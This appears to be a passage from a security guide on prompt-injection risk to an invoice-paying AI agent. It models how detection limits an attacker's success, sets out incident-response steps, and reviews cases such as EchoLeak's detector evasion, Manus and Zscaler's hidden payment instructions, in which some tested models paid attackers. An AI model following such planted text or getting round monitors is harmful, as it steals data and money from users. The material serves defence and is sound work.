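Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. If an attempt fails, the company notices with probability d and stops the attacker for good. The attacker gets another try only after a failure that nobody noticed, so the chance S of succeeding before detection satisfies

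S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S,

which gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If p is 0.2%, about the rate for single attempts against Claude Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, and d is 5%, then S is about 3.9%. Without detection, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 33% chance (1 − 0.998²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. A monitor that catches only one failed attempt in 20 removes most of the risk in this example, because the attacker makes only about 19 attempts on average before succeeding or being caught.

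The table gives the chance of success for other values. The last three columns set no limit on the number of attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | 200 attempts, no detection | d = 1% | d = 5% | d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 33% | 17% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 98% | 67% | 29% | 9.3% |
| 20% | Almost 100% | 96% | 83% | 56% |

Monitoring helps most when the company is much more likely to notice a failed attack than the attacker is to succeed, so it can't make up for a model that follows one injection in five.

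The formula holds only if a blocked attacker never returns, but a thief can write again from a new address. A thief who came back under ten names would succeed about a third of the time, almost as often as one who made 200 attempts undetected. When the team catches an attempt, it should therefore block the sender and also look for the weakness the attacker was probing.

The formula also uses the same d for every attack, although some failures leave no trace, such as faint text that the model missed. Suppose half of all attackers use methods that the monitor never detects, and the monitor catches 10% of failed attempts by the rest. The average detection rate is still 5%, but the average chance of success within 200 attempts is 17%, not 3.9%. A slow response also raises the chance of success. If someone reviews the alarms only once a day, a thief can send all 200 invoices overnight.

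Attackers learn, so p doesn't stay the same either. If an attacker needs m failures to find a version that works, the chance that all of them go unnoticed is (1 − d)ᵐ. With d = 5% and m = 50, that chance is 8%. But an attacker who rehearses on a copy of the agent, as OpenAI's GPT-Red did with the vending machine, fails where the company can't see it. If the rehearsed invoice then works half the time on the real agent, S rises to 95%.

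The team can estimate d from its adaptive tests by counting the failed attempts that would have led someone to act. A flag in a log that nobody reads doesn't count. The most realistic check is to get management's permission, send a few test invoices without warning the staff who handle alarms, and time their response.

### What to do after a successful attack

Suppose a supplier phones to say that a £10,000 payment never arrived. The company's records show that a clerk changed the supplier's bank account nine days earlier, after reading a false summary which said the supplier had confirmed the change by phone. The team should respond in this order:

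1. **Stop the agent.** Hold the payments it has already drafted as well, since they may include other false ones. Any clerk should be able to do this without waiting for an engineer. Save the current session before closing it, and process urgent invoices by hand.

2. **Revoke its credentials.** Cancel the agent's passwords, access keys and open sessions, including those for supplier portals. Changing passwords may not be enough. In a demonstration described in Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, the attack shared the victim's Google Drive files with the attacker, whose access would survive a password change. The team should therefore also look for new file shares, mail-forwarding rules and user accounts.

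3. **Trace what it read and did.** Work back from the false payment to the summary, and from the summary to the email or invoice behind it. Then work forward from that item to every session that read it and every action that followed. Search the log for the same bank account and similar wording, because the attacker may have sent other versions. If the agent starts a new session for each invoice, this takes much less time.

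4. **Clear poisoned memory.** An injection can survive in the agent's notes, as Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023, and the problem has persisted. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports four attacks on agents by research teams within ten days, one of which used poisoned memory. Restore the notes from a copy made before the first malicious item arrived. Asking the agent to find and delete the bad notes would mean giving it the injection to read again. Saved summaries and search indexes need the same treatment.

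5. **Reverse its actions.** Restore the supplier's old account number, cancel false drafts and ask the bank to recall the payment. Someone should phone the bank as soon as the fraud comes to light, while colleagues deal with the first four steps, because a thief can move the money on within hours. The company can't reverse a contract leak, but it can warn the supplier.

6. **Report the attack.** The risk owner, the insurer, the police and the model provider all need to know. If personal data has leaked, UK and EU law generally allows 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

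7. **Retest and revisit the acceptance.** Reproduce the attack on the test copy, fix the weakness, and try new variations that nobody used while designing the fix. The risk owner then decides whether to restart the agent, and with what limits, and the team updates the acceptance record.

The order matters most when the team is unsure what happened. If it restores the supplier's record but leaves the agent running, the same injection may produce another false summary the next day.

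Sometimes only the vendor can fix the weakness. Researchers at Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to install anything, and the public learned of it on 11 June. But for about four months, customers were exposed to a flaw they couldn't have known about. Until the vendor fixes such a flaw, a company depends on the limits it has set on the AI system and on its own monitoring.

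### Demonstrations on real products

The EchoLeak attack needed only one email, which the victim didn't have to open. The email was worded like a request to its human recipient, which got it past Microsoft's injection detector. When the victim later asked Copilot about internal matters, Copilot retrieved the email along with private files and put data from those files in an image's address. The victim's software loaded the image automatically, sending the data to the attacker. An allowlist should have blocked the request, but it permitted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses.

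SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft classed the flaw as critical. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of someone using prompt injection to take data from a working product. A research team carried out the attack, and Microsoft found no evidence that criminals had used the flaw. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

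Salt Labs' attack on Manus was also a demonstration. Its code was harmless, and Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme before publishing it. The attack no longer works, but the flaw wasn't the first in Manus. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes an earlier one, in which an injection made the agent open an internal programming server to the internet and give the attacker the password.

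### Attempts by outsiders

In April 2026, Google published a study of what real attackers were doing, based on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Software first picked out pages with typical attack phrases, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions. Gemini then judged the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it was out of place on the page, and people checked the results. Most of the early matches were false alarms from research papers and articles about prompt injection.

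Many of the genuine injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests that AI agents leave a site alone. A small number aimed to steal data, and others told agents to delete the user's files. Google considered them unsophisticated and found few signs of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute numbers, so readers can't tell how common they are. The search also missed injections with unusual wording and most social media. Nor does a web archive contain private email, which is how most forged invoices would arrive.

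The security company Forcepoint published its own findings the same week. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes one injection that contained a PayPal link, a fixed amount of $5,000 and instructions for completing the payment. Forcepoint's researcher took this detail as a sign that the author meant to use the injection immediately. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspected organised tools.

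Unit 42 found a scam advertisement, first reported in December 2025, containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working review system. Defenders seldom find out which injections work, so Unit 42 rates their severity by what the attacker wants. An injection rated critical may therefore never have harmed anyone.

The clearest evidence of criminal intent comes from the security company Zscaler, whose *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* was covered in the press in July 2026. In one campaign, criminals built a website that looked like the documentation for a programming library and pushed it up the search results. Hidden text told agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. Zscaler then tested 26 models in an agent that had browsing and payment tools, no spending limit and no real money.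 Two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash made the payment. A list of approved recipients would have stopped it, but a spending cap would not have, because the amount was so small.

The other campaign used a fake version of the website of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two of the 26 models accepted the fake as genuine in some tests, but none did when Zscaler also gave them the real site. This result supports checking an invoice against the supplier's record, although choosing between two websites is easier than spotting a false bank account.

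### Losses and frequency

Zscaler doesn't identify any payment by an agent in actual use. The cryptocurrency wallet on the fake documentation site had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, and Zscaler thinks the criminals may have used the wallet in earlier attacks. Even a payment of the requested amount wouldn't have proved that an agent made it, because the site showed human visitors the same payment options. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless lists unauthorised payments and financial losses, and is marked as AI-generated. A company that counted such entries as losses would overestimate how often attacks succeed.

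Official records could also undercount prompt injection attacks. If a hidden instruction in an invoice diverts a payment, the company may report ordinary invoice fraud without discovering the instruction. Data theft may go unnoticed altogether.

Other figures measure criminals' interest or related attacks. The security company Bitsight followed 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026). Combined mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and a common standard for connecting agents to tools rose by 67%, so the rise for injection alone is unknown. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* reports that the number of agent skills, or add-ons, that the security company ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000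 in the first half of 2026. Those add-ons endanger anyone who installs them, but the accounts-payable agent doesn't need to install any.

None of these sources gives a rate per company, so the team's own log is the best guide to how many campaigns it faces. If campaigns arrive independently at a steady rate and the monitor would notice every one, seeing none in six months puts the 95% upper limit at about six a year. If the monitor would notice only half, the upper limit is about 12 a year, which is above the ten the finance director assumed. Five campaigns in the first three months would suggest about 20 a year. With a success rate of up to 18% and £10,000 lost per success, the expected annual loss would be up to £36,000, above the company's limit of £20,000. The finance director would then have to reconsider the agent before the six-month acceptance ran out.
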